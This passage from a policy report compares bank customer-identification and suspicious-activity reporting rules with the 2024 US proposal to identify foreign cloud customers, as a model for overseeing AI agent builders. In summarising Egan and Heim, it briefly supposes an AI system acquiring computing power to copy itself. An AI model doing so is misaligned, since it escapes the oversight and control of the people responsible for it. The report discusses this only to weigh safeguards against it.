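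Under a separate American regulation, the New York bank has to assess the Kenyan bank instead. It considers the Kenyan bank's business and markets, the purpose and expected use of the account, and the history of the relationship. It also considers how Kenya supervises its banks and any available information about the Kenyan bank's record on money laundering. If a payment looks odd, the New York bank can ask the Kenyan bank about the importer, and restrict or close the account if the answers are poor.

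American banks must do more checks on foreign banks that have offshore licences or are licensed in countries that an international body or the Treasury has singled out over money laundering. An American bank must find out whether such a bank lets other foreign banks use its account at the American bank. If so, the American bank must take reasonable steps to assess the risk, including identifying those other banks where appropriate. If the foreign bank's shares are not publicly traded, the American bank must also identify each owner of 10% or more.

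Some correspondent accounts, called payable-through accounts, let the foreign bank's customers direct payments themselves, for example by writing cheques on the account. FATF expects the correspondent to satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked everyone with direct access and can supply the information on request. For higher-risk foreign banks, the American regulation goes further and requires the American bank to obtain the identity of anyone who can direct transactions through the account. It is sensible to treat these people differently from the foreign bank's other customers, because someone who can give the American bank orders is close to being its customer.

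Danske Bank's Estonian branch shows what can happen when a foreign bank lies to American banks. The branch served thousands of customers from outside Estonia, many of them Russian, and moved about $160 billion for them through American banks before closing that business in early 2016. According to the US Justice Department, Danske knew by February 2014 that some of these customers were making highly suspicious and potentially criminal transactions. It misled the American banks about its controls and customers to keep its access to dollars. Danske pleaded guilty to bank fraud conspiracy in December 2022 and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

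A correspondent bank can still be at fault when the bank it serves has lied to it. In 2020 New York's financial regulator fined Deutsche Bank $150 million, partly because it had kept serving Danske Bank's Estonian branch despite warning signs, including some in the payments themselves.

### When a technology firm brings the customers

In banking-as-a-service, a licensed bank provides accounts or cards that a financial-technology firm sells under its own brand. The firm designs the app, recruits the users and often collects their identity documents. Its position between the bank and the customer is roughly that of an agent builder between a model developer and the end user.

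The bank's duty depends on whether the users are its customers. If each user opens an account at the bank, the bank must identify them all, even if they have only dealt with the app. If the technology firm opens a single account for its own business, the firm is the customer. Pooled accounts are harder, because the bank may hold thousands of people's money under the firm's name.

In 2016 guidance on prepaid cards, American regulators said that a cardholder who can reload the card or draw credit on it is the bank's customer, even when the money sits in a pooled account in the name of the company that manages the cards. What the cardholder can do with the account therefore matters more than the name on it. The guidance does not cover every kind of pooled account, so a bank still has to examine how each arrangement works.

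A bank that must identify the users can delegate the work in two ways, with very different legal consequences. The identification rule lets it rely on another financial institution under three conditions:

- the reliance is reasonable in the circumstances;
- the other institution has its own anti-money-laundering duties and a federal financial regulator, such as a banking agency or the Securities and Exchange Commission;
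- the other institution signs a contract requiring it to certify every year that it has implemented its programme and will perform the bank's checks.

If a bank meets these conditions, regulators will not hold it responsible for the other institution's mistakes. FATF is stricter and leaves final responsibility with the bank that relies on another institution.

Most technology firms have no such federal regulator, even if a state licenses them to transmit money. A bank can still have them collect documents and run checks as its agents, but the bank remains responsible for the results. Under the 2016 guidance, banks should have immediate access to the identification records and the right to audit the firm's work.

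| Who approaches the American bank | Whom the bank must identify beyond the direct customer | Use of the intermediary's checks |
|---|---|---|
| A regulated American institution with a pooled account for its clients | Generally nobody | The institution checks its own clients |
| A foreign bank with an ordinary correspondent account | Generally nobody | Acceptable if the bank's assessment of the foreign bank supports it |
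| A foreign bank in a designated higher-risk group | Other foreign banks using the account, where appropriate, and anyone who can direct payments from a payable-through account | The foreign bank may supply the information |
| An investment fund that pools investors' money | Generally only a person who controls it | The fund may name that person |
| A technology firm whose users open accounts at the bank | Every user | The firm may act as agent, but the bank stays responsible |
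| A company managing reloadable prepaid cards | Every cardholder | The company may act as agent, but the bank stays responsible |

These are minimum duties, and a bank may need to ask for more if the risk is high.

Metropolitan Commercial Bank in New York issued prepaid cards through MovoCash, an outside company that managed the programme. In 2020 criminals opened card accounts and used them to move hundreds of millions of dollars in stolen unemployment benefits. The Federal Reserve found that the bank lacked adequate procedures for verifying applicants' identities and had managed its outside partner poorly. In October 2023 the Federal Reserve and New York's regulator fined the bank about $29.5 million in total and ordered improvements.

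The bank could not defend itself by blaming MovoCash, because the cardholders were the bank's own customers. Such responsibility gives banks a strong reason to supervise their partners. But the fines were small compared with the stolen benefits, and the regulators acted three years after the fraud.

A bank can also depend too heavily on an intermediary's records of who owns what. Synapse, a company that connected technology firms to banks, went bankrupt in April 2024. More than 100,000 people lost access to their money, and the court-appointed trustee estimated that $65 million to $96 million was missing. Even correct identity documents would not have shown the banks how much each person was owed.

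### What banks rely on from outside

Even a diligent bank can do little without information from others. It verifies people's identities largely through passports, driving licences and other government-issued records. It can also quickly compare a customer's details with a credit bureau's data, but a thief who has bought someone's name, birth date and Social Security number may pass this check.

Company registers are less dependable. American states register companies, but most do not collect the names of the ultimate owners. Britain has published owners' names since 2016, but for years its register accepted filings with little checking. Britain began requiring directors and major owners to verify their identities only in November 2025. Registers in other countries may be better or worse, which is one reason a foreign holding company makes an account riskier.

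FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), a manual from a council of federal regulators, directs examiners to assess each bank's compliance with the identification rule. Federal law requires every regular examination, usually held every 12 to 18 months, to include a review of the bank's anti-money-laundering programme. Banks must also keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes, so examiners can test individual files as well as the written policy. BIS, by contrast, has seldom reviewed chip companies' compliance programmes.

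Foreign banks are harder to examine, but American authorities can subpoena records from any foreign bank with a correspondent account in the United States. If the foreign bank neither complies nor contests the demand, the government can order the American bank to close the account within ten business days. The threat is effective because few international banks can operate without dollars.

Regulators can ultimately revoke a bank's licence. The European Central Bank revoked that of Versobank, an Estonian bank, in March 2018, after Estonia's regulator found serious and lasting breaches of anti-money-laundering rules. In the United States, a national bank convicted of money laundering faces a hearing on whether to revoke its charter. Regulators rarely revoke licences because closing a large bank would also hurt its honest customers. But a bank cannot lawfully operate without a licence, so it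 risks losing much more than the amount of a fine.

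## Suspicious-activity reports and the measured results of anti-money-laundering rules

A bank that finds signs of crime in a customer's account has to tell the government, usually through a suspicious-activity report. American financial institutions filed 4.8 million of these in fiscal 2025. The Cato Institute argues against broad customer checks for AI partly by claiming that such reporting is expensive and leads to few investigations. Cato's figures combine several kinds of report with investigations by a single agency, but the system doesn't look efficient on better figures either.

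### From an alert to a report

Banks run software that checks payments against fixed rules and each account's history. The $400,000 that the Columbus dental supplier received from a Cypriot shell company would set off an alert because it is five times what the bank expected in a month. An analyst would then read the customer's file, look up the shell company and perhaps ask the two owners for an invoice. Most alerts do not lead to a suspicious-activity report. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, 19 institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts.

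If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, the bank must file a suspicious-activity report. Under the test in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the transaction involves illegal activity or is meant to evade the reporting rules. It must also report one that has no apparent lawful purpose, or that doesn't fit the customer, if it can find no reasonable explanation. For some other offences, the threshold rises to $25,000 if the bank cannot identify a suspect, and there is no minimum when a bank insider is involved, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

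A bank has 30 days to file a report after detecting the suspicious facts, as the law firm Gunster explains in *SAR Filers Beware*. If it has no suspect, it may take another 30 days to look for one. If the laundering is still going on, the bank must also telephone the authorities immediately. The parallel rule for mutual funds, reproduced in QuickCen's *Reports by mutual funds of suspicious transactions*, sets the same limits.

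The owners of the dental supplier would never learn of the report. A regulation that FinCEN (2011) revised makes the report confidential, along with any information that would reveal its existence. Secrecy prevents a launderer from moving the money or threatening the bank's staff, but it also means an innocent customer cannot correct a mistake.

Federal law protects a bank from lawsuits by customers it has reported. Gunster warns that this protection is not absolute, and courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. Banks would hesitate to report customers on incomplete evidence if they had no protection, but the protection also means that an unnecessary report carries little legal risk.

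FinCEN stores the reports in a database open to 464 federal, state and local agencies. Their staff ran 2.52 million searches through FinCEN's tool in fiscal 2025, and federal partners with a more direct connection ran another 61.38 million. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's inspector general found that FinCEN fell short of several data-protection requirements, including in its data agreements with agencies. The experience in banking therefore gives some support to Cato's worry about large stores of sensitive customer records.

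### Automatic reports of cash

Financial institutions must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deals in more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not they suspect wrongdoing, and even if the customer splits the amount between branches. The report includes the customer's name, address, Social Security or taxpayer number, and identity document number. A bank cannot skip the form for an individual it has known for decades, as the Cato Institute complains, but the regulations on eCFR free banks from reporting cash dealings with "exempt persons", who include listed companies and many established business customers.

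American law requires three other routine reports, and FinCEN publishes the volumes of all five together:

| Report | Trigger | Who files it | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity | Suspected crime or unexplained activity, usually of $5,000 or more | Financial institutions | 4.3 million | 4.8 million |
| Currency transaction | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | Financial institutions | 20.6 million | 21.5 million |
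| Foreign accounts | Accounts abroad worth more than $10,000 in total | The account holder | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |
| Cash received by a business | More than $10,000 in one transaction or several related ones | The business | 431,800 | 420,400 |
| Cash crossing the border | More than $10,000 entering or leaving the country | Travellers and shippers | 128,100 | 132,400 |

A fixed threshold is easy to apply but also easy to avoid. Someone with $27,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 on each of three days. This is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime even when the money is lawful. A bank that notices it must file a suspicious-activity report, which can be more informative than the report the criminal was trying to avoid. But shopkeepers who split their deposits to avoid paperwork were also committing a crime. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined a sample of structuring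 cases in which the IRS had seized money, and found that in about nine out of ten the money came from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

Investigators never look at most cash reports. Financial institutions filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal, according to RegReport's summary of the findings, *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972 and would have been $72,880 in 2023 if the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation. That adjustment would have removed at least 90% of the reports each year since 2014. GAO concluded that FinCEN could cut the number of unused reports without making the rest less useful to investigators.

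A lower reporting threshold can be unmanageable. In 2025 FinCEN ordered money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in some areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. One small business estimated that its reports would rise from nine a week to 50,000, according to the Cato Institute (2026). The estimate comes from a lawsuit against the order, so it is probably high.

### Where Cato's figures come from

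According to Cato's commentary on AI, bank reporting cost $59 billion in one year and produced 28 million reports, but only 275 IRS investigations. All three figures come from *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, by Cato's own analyst (Anthony, 2026).

The 28.7 million reports are the fiscal 2025 total for all five rows of the table. Three-quarters are automatic cash reports, and only 17% are suspicious-activity reports. Anthony (2026) told Congress that financial institutions had to file all 28.7 million on their customers, but about 2.4 million came from travellers, ordinary businesses and people declaring their own foreign accounts.

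The 275 investigations are an estimate. The IRS had not yet published its total for 2025, so Anthony assumed 2,631 criminal investigations, the average of earlier years. FinCEN says that 11.7% of the investigations opened by the IRS's criminal division started from one of these reports, and that 89.3% of those started from a suspicious-activity report. Multiplying 2,631 by both percentages gives 275. Anthony therefore seems to have left out investigations that began with a cash report, although he counted the cash reports themselves. Including every type of report gives about 308 investigations.

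That error is small compared with leaving out every other agency. The FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, Homeland Security and state police forces also use the reports, and nobody has published how many of their cases began with one. Anthony suspects the FBI's number is embarrassing. He instead offers a more generous comparison, based on the 5,957 people arrested by the FBI in fiscal 2025 whom FinCEN describes as "tied to" the reports. That is one arrest for every 4,800 reports of all kinds, or one for every 800 suspicious-activity reports.

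The cost figure is the weakest of the three. It comes from a study by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and so has a reason to stress how expensive compliance is. The study covers Canada as well as the United States. King & Spalding's *Potential Paths To Modernizing The Bank Secrecy Act* cites a LexisNexis total of $61 billion for both countries, so $59 billion may be the American share. Both figures cover all spending on "financial crime compliance", which is broader than filing reports. In a 2018 GAO review of 11 banks' direct costs of complying with anti-money-laundering law, reporting accounted for 28% on average and verifying customers' identities for 29%. If the 28% share held across the industry, it would still spend roughly $17 billion of the $59 billion on a reporting system whose results nobody measures properly.

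### What investigators use the reports for

FinCEN prefers to count how often agencies use the data. The IRS's criminal division searched the data in 94% of its cases in fiscal 2025. In nearly 80% of the investigations the division opened, the main suspect appeared in a suspicious-activity report, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026). At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to suspicious-activity or cash reports ranged from 15.1% for international terrorism to 47.6% for a programme against organised drug crime.

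These percentages show that reports about suspects exist, but not that the reports helped. A drug dealer who runs a car wash will have cash reports on file whether or not anyone reads them. Banks also file some suspicious-activity reports because they have learned from a subpoena that a customer is under investigation. FinCEN's survey of users provides more direct evidence. In it, 90% of about 1,400 respondents said that the data helped identify new leads. But the response rate was low, as FinCEN warns in a footnote, and people who get free information have little reason to call it useless.

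Better evidence would require agencies to record which reports contributed to a case. GAO found in 2022 that they usually do not, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which reports were useful (MeriTalk quotes the finding). GAO later recommended a consistent method for tracking the outcomes of the government's work against illicit finance.

Anthony goes further with the same figures, arguing that if the reports mainly help after investigators already have a suspect, the government could get the records with a warrant instead of collecting them on everyone. But investigators may not know which bank to approach. American law already partly solves this problem through section 314(a) requests, in which FinCEN asks financial institutions whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive responses.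 The requests require credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering, but not a warrant.

Targeted requests could probably replace many cash reports, but they cannot replace a report that reveals a suspect nobody was looking for, such as the Columbus supplier. A nontrivial share of IRS criminal investigations, about one in nine, starts from a bank or cash report.

### Estimates of the effect on crime

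The best-known estimate comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's report *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows Resulting from Drug Trafficking and Other Transnational Organized Crimes* (2011). The office combined earlier studies of criminal income and estimated that about $1.6 trillion, or 2.7% of world output, was available for laundering through the financial system in 2009. It estimated that authorities had seized or frozen about 0.2% of that amount.

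Both numbers are rough, because criminals do not report their proceeds and many governments keep poor records of what they seize. But even the low end of the UN's range for laundered money, 2.1% of world output, would raise the seizure rate only to about 0.26%. Europol later found higher rates in the European Union, where authorities provisionally seized about 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated about 1.1%.

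Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, added costs to the comparison in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). He put criminal proceeds at about $3 trillion a year, recovered funds at about $3 billion and the worldwide cost of compliance at about $300 billion. On these figures, the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost banks and their customers about a hundred times what authorities recover. More broadly, Pol complains that governments judge the system by whether countries and banks follow the standards, and seldom ask whether crime falls. His cost figure, like Cato's, has the weakness of relying on industry surveys, and his estimate of proceeds is as uncertain as the UN's.

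Defenders of the rules reply that seizures are the wrong measure. If banks deterred every launderer, authorities would have nothing to seize. A trafficker who cannot use an ordinary bank account has to pay couriers, front companies and professional launderers, which makes the crime less profitable. This is plausible, but nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect is. A lasting rise in launderers' fees would be some evidence that the effect exists.

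Prosecutors also use financial records to prove crimes unrelated to recovering money. In fiscal 2023 to 2025, an average of 88.6% of the cases that the IRS's criminal division recommended for prosecution had a report associated with the main suspect. Those cases had a 98% conviction rate and an average sentence of 42 months. FinCEN gives no comparable figures for cases without reports, so it is unclear how much the reports contributed.

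The case for suspicious-activity reports is stronger in sanctions enforcement. FinCEN analysts used them to trace about $9 billion that Iranian networks may have moved through shadow banking in 2024, according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*. The government can use such an analysis to decide which companies to cut off from the dollar, even if it never seizes the money. No single bank could have produced the analysis, because each saw only its own customers' payments.

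Speed seems to matter more to recovery than the volume of reports. FinCEN runs a separate programme that helps victims of online fraud and their banks recover stolen money. Victims and banks reported $362.6 million to it in fiscal 2025, and FinCEN's partners abroad and in law enforcement froze half of that money. In these cases somebody complained quickly and knew where the money had gone, so we can infer little from the rate about laundering in general. But a bank that takes the full 30 days to report the Columbus payment will probably be too late to stop it.

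### Why banks report too much

Defensive filing happens because banks are penalized for failing to report laundering but not for filing useless reports. Suppose a report costs a bank $500 in staff time, and failing to report actual laundering costs it $100,000 on average in fines and legal fees. The bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 0.5% chance of being criminal, because 0.5% of $100,000 is $500. If the expected penalty rises to $1 million, the cut-off falls to 0.05%. At either cut-off, nearly all the bank's borderline reports will be about innocent people. Investigators lose time and customers lose privacy, but the bank bears neither loss.

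The economist Előd Takáts modeled this problem formally in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, higher fines at first make banks more careful, but beyond a certain point they lead banks to file so many uninformative reports that the informative ones are hard to find. He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, to give banks a reason to file fewer. No government seems to have tried such a fee.

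The penalties are large enough to have this effect. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fines in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank, and in August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million over its monitoring programme and reporting (The Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026)). Both cases involved serious failures, but other banks still learn from them that failing to report is dangerous, and no bank has faced a comparable fine for reporting too much.

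The number of defensive reports is harder to establish. Suspicious-activity reports rose by about 12% between fiscal 2022 and 2025, but fraud may also have risen. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports, although investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The government also causes some useless reports. About 80% of the reports on cannabis businesses flag nothing suspicious beyond the customer's trade, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). Banks file them because cannabis remains illegal under federal law and FinCEN's guidance tells them to.

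### Customers who lose their accounts

A bank can also reduce its risk by refusing customers. De-risking means dropping a whole class of customers, most of them lawful, because checking each one would cost more than the accounts earn. A small money-transfer company might bring a bank a few thousand dollars a year in fees, which isn't enough to pay an analyst to study its payments to Somalia, let alone a fine.

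Money-transfer companies have been among the hardest hit. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of responding companies and 45% of their agents no longer had access to a bank account. Migrants who use these companies then have to find a more expensive service or send cash informally, which is harder for investigators to trace. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, which represents American charities that work abroad, found that about two-thirds of these charities also had difficulties with banking, most often delayed transfers, though only about 6% had lost an account.

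Location can also count against a customer. GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border and reported in 2018 that about 80% limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers attracted closer regulatory scrutiny. Banks had also closed branches in the region, in part because of anti-money-laundering rules and customers moving online.

Most of this evidence comes from surveys in which banks or rejected customers gave their own explanations. Banks may blame regulation when they dropped customers for being unprofitable. Secrecy rules make this hard to check because a bank cannot tell a customer that it filed a report before closing the account. In its April 2026 proposal, FinCEN (2026) acknowledges that "one-size-fits-all approaches to customer risk" can lead banks to refuse entire categories of customers.

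### Judging programmes by their results

American regulators have been trying since 2020 to make banks focus on useful work. That year, FinCEN asked whether it should define an effective anti-money-laundering programme partly by how useful the programme's information was to the government. Congress then passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which directs banks to give more attention to risky customers than to safe ones and requires the Treasury to publish national priorities.

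FinCEN's first proposed rule to implement the Act, in July 2024, would have required "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed" programmes built on a formal risk assessment. Banks objected that the assessment would become another form to complete. They also feared that examiners would still punish them for spending less time on low-risk customers, which the draft did not clearly permit. FinCEN withdrew the proposal and issued a new one in April 2026.

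The new version separates the design of a programme from its operation. Under FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a sound design must contain internal controls that include risk assessment, independent testing, a compliance officer based in the United States, and staff training. If a bank has all of these, FinCEN generally would not take enforcement action unless the bank failed significantly or systemically to carry them out. Banking regulators would usually have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking major action against a bank's programme. In deciding whether to act, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank had supplied "highly useful information" to investigators and whether it used effective new tools such as AI.

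This should give banks less reason to file defensively, since a bank with a generally sound programme would no longer risk punishment over a single missed report. FinCEN had already told banks in October 2025 that they need not document every decision not to file, and that cash deposits just under $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. But a bank with an impressive manual and careless staff could escape punishment until the damage was large, depending largely on what counts as systemic.

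The proposal also depends on information that the government mostly lacks. FinCEN can hardly reward a bank for useful reports when investigators don't record which ones they used. As of 30 November 2026, the rule was still a proposal, as WilmerHale notes, though the Federal Reserve had issued a matching proposal in July.

The Treasury is also considering higher thresholds for suspicious-activity and cash reports. According to PYMNTS, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the department might give banks credit for how long they had known a customer. That would spare many long-standing customers, but it would also help criminals who buy a company with an existing account.

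## The 2024 proposed US rule on identifying cloud customers

American law does not require cloud companies to identify their customers as banks must, so someone may be able to rent a server under a false name with an e-mail address and a payment card. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed an identification rule for cloud companies that borrows heavily from bank law. The proposal appears to be dormant, and it would have done little about AI agents because it covers rented infrastructure and foreign customers. An American agent builder that calls a model through the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's, would largely fall outside it.

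### How the proposal came about

*Executive Order 13984* (2021), which President Trump signed on the last full day of his first term, told Commerce to write the rule. The order concerned infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computing power, storage and networks over the internet. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to spy and steal data, then moving to new servers before investigators could obtain the records. Some rented from foreign resellers that might not know who their customers were, so investigators could not get a name through a court order. The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose a rule. Commerce asked for comments in September 2021, received 21, and published a draft more than two years later.

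In the meantime, AI created a second reason to identify cloud customers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that companies supplying computing power for AI check their customers. They opposed a blanket ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies because they thought it would lose American cloud companies business and push China towards its own hardware. A cloud company can limit or shut off a customer's computing power at any time, but an exporter cannot recall a chip it has shipped.

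To use that control well, a cloud company has to know how much computing power a customer uses as well as the customer's name. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the checks to start above a threshold, measured in the total number of operations a customer's work requires. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which is simple to convert to operations. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and, at $2 an hour, cost $140 million, a sum few customers spend.

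Under the scheme, cloud companies would keep records on these large customers, look for fraud, and report any customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could order them to cut a customer off. It would also get early warning of sudden advances in AI and build its own expertise. Egan and Heim allowed for extending the scheme to American customers and to companies that train models in their own data centres.

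They did not try to cover running finished models, which is most of what an agent builder does. They considered one case involving agents, where an AI system tries to acquire computing power, perhaps to make copies of itself. Checking that every customer is a real legal entity would make that harder.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 adopted part of this approach. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports when foreign customers train powerful models on American infrastructure, and to have foreign resellers verify their customers' identities. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden tied the order to the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. The emergency-powers law behind both orders addresses foreign threats, which is why the proposal covers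 only foreign customers.

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* combined the two orders in one proposed rule, published on 29 January 2024. The public had until 29 April to comment. Commerce expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule.

### Who is a provider, and who is foreign

Under the proposal, a provider is any US person that offers an IaaS product, even as a free trial. To count as IaaS, a product must let the customer run software that is "not predefined", such as an operating system of the customer's choice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* calls the definition intentionally expansive. It includes ordinary servers, proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, but excludes domain name registration.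 American resellers are also providers, although they may adopt the identification programme of the company whose service they resell. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies are not providers.

Each provider would need a written customer identification programme. The main duties would apply only to accounts with a foreign customer or a foreign beneficial owner, so the provider would first have to determine who is foreign. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. A beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it.

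Suppose an American owns half of a Delaware software company, a Canadian living in Toronto owns 30%, and a German living in Berlin owns 20%. The company is a US person, but its cloud provider would still have to verify the Canadian's identity. The provider could ignore the German unless she had substantial control of the company. If the Canadian moved to Seattle, he would count as a US person and the account would no longer come under the rule. A foreign hacker who rented servers while staying in a Seattle hotel would also count as a US person, so the rule would not cover that account either.

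In practice, a provider would have to question Americans as well, because it can't know that a customer is American without asking. Commerce's introduction says that providers would collect basic data from all prospective customers, but the binding text requires this only for foreign ones. A provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be American, but the text does not say how much evidence is enough. This is a serious weakness, because a foreign hacker could avoid the rest of the rule by using a stolen American identity or by paying an American to pose as the owner of a shell company.

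### What the provider would collect

For each foreign customer or beneficial owner, the provider would collect:

- a name and address, and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- for a company, the jurisdiction in which it is organised and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
- an e-mail address and telephone number;
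- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access.

The last item would be the most useful to an investigator, because it could link an account to a device or a location. It is also the most intrusive, because it would record when and from where a customer worked. The text lists it among the information to collect before opening an account, even though the customer has not yet logged in at that point.

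The provider would then verify identities using documents, other methods such as comparison with outside records, or both. If verification failed, its procedures would have to cover when to refuse or close the account, what the customer could do in the meantime, and some form of redress, since honest customers sometimes fail identity checks. Providers would keep the records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

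### Foreign resellers

A provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification programme that met the same minimum standards. The reseller would question its own customers and keep records on them. The provider would collect a description of the reseller's programme, report on it to Commerce every year, and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request.

If a provider received evidence that a reseller was not following its written programme, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, the proposed rule would require the provider to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

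These duties are stricter than a New York bank's duties towards an ordinary foreign correspondent bank, because the provider would have to make the reseller meet an American standard. But the provider would still not know the names of the reseller's customers, and it would depend on outsiders or its own monitoring for evidence that the reseller was careless.

### Certification and the exemption

Every year, each provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed its programme and updated it for new services and threats. On an accompanying form, it would report its number of customers, its foreign resellers, and the tools it uses to detect malicious activity and large AI training runs. It would also report how many foreign customers' accounts it had not verified, and when it would shut down each one if verification kept failing. Commerce could then assess the providers it considered risky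 and request an audit.

Commerce could exempt a provider from the identification duties if it set up an abuse-deterrence programme. The provider would define red flags, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, watch for them and respond, for example by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. Senior managers or directors would approve the programme. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and joined an industry group for sharing threat data. It would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and could revoke the exemption at any time.

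The exemption lets a cloud provider monitor what an account does instead of verifying who the customer is. This is sensible for a company that can see attack traffic leaving its servers, and it would catch some hackers whose false papers are good enough to pass an identity check. But after an attack, investigators might have a detailed record of the traffic and no verified name. Much of the exemption's wording follows the identity-theft rules that American regulators issued for banks and other creditors in 2007.

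### What came from bank law and what was missing

The law firm Blank Rome compares the identification programme to the customer information that banks keep. The programme's rules on identity closely resemble those for banks, but it bears little resemblance to what a bank does after identifying a customer.

| Feature | Banks | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of identification | A reasonable belief that the bank knows the customer's true identity | The same, for foreign customers |
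| Identification number | Required | Not required |
| Owners of a company | Everyone with 25% or more, plus one person in control | Everyone with 25% or more, and everyone with substantial control |
| Purpose of the account | The bank must understand it | No duty to ask |
| Monitoring | Continuing, for suspicious transactions | Periodic checks that the customer's details are still accurate |
| Suspicious activity | The bank must report it | No general duty to report |
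| Records | Five years after the account closes | Two years after the account closes or the last use |

Commerce left out identification numbers because commenters had persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome. It asked whether providers should have to report red flags to the government, but the draft does not require it. In its cost analysis, Commerce assumes that providers would check customers against government lists of known malicious actors, as banks do with lists of suspected terrorists, but the binding text does not require this either.

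The proposed rule wouldn't require cloud companies to ask customers what they plan to use the servers for, and this is the omission that matters most for AI agents. A bank that knows an account belongs to a dental supplier can recognise payments that don't fit that business, but a cloud company that knows only a customer's name, address and card number has no stated purpose to compare with what the customer's servers do.

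Commerce also borrowed from the law on foreign banks. Since 2001, section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act has let the Treasury impose "special measures" on a country or foreign bank that it finds to be a major money-laundering concern. Four of the five measures make American banks collect or report information, and the fifth restricts or bans accounts. The proposal has two special measures, both similar to the fifth. One would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts for anyone in a country where many people used American cloud services for cyberattacks or sold them to people who did. The other would target a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct.

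The Treasury's version can do severe damage. In February 2018 it proposed to cut off ABLV, a Latvian bank, and within two weeks the European Central Bank had declared that the bank was failing. A hacker cut off from American servers, however, can rent from a European or Asian company instead, and would have plenty of time to switch because providers would have at least 180 days to comply. In its introduction, Commerce says a measure would take effect 30 days after publication, but this doesn't match the binding text. Each measure would expire after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. A ban on a whole country would affect every honest customer there, so the Secretary would have to weigh the harm to legitimate business.

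### Reports on AI training

Providers would have to report any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities. Commerce would set the technical conditions later, and Morrison Foerster warned that the definition of such models might include every sufficiently large model. Executive Order 14110 had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the FRONTIER Act.

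The rule would apply to several kinds of deal. In one of Commerce's examples, an American company invests in a foreign start-up and pays partly in credits for its own computing power, with reason to believe the start-up will use them to train such a model. In another, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign customer and would have to report if it learned partway through that the result would be more capable than planned.

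A provider's duty to report depends on what it knows. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that wilful blindness counts as knowledge, a definition Commerce took from its export rules. A provider would have 15 days to report. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to tell the provider, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the dates of the run and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protects the finished model's parameters and any thefts or similar incidents in the previous four years.

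This part of the rule most closely resembles Egan and Heim's proposal, but it is weaker. The government would learn who was training a large model, but the rule would give it no power to stop a training run merely because the model was dangerous. The special measures would apply only to people or countries linked to malicious cyber activity. Providers exempted for running abuse-deterrence programmes would still have to file these reports.

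### Penalties and cost

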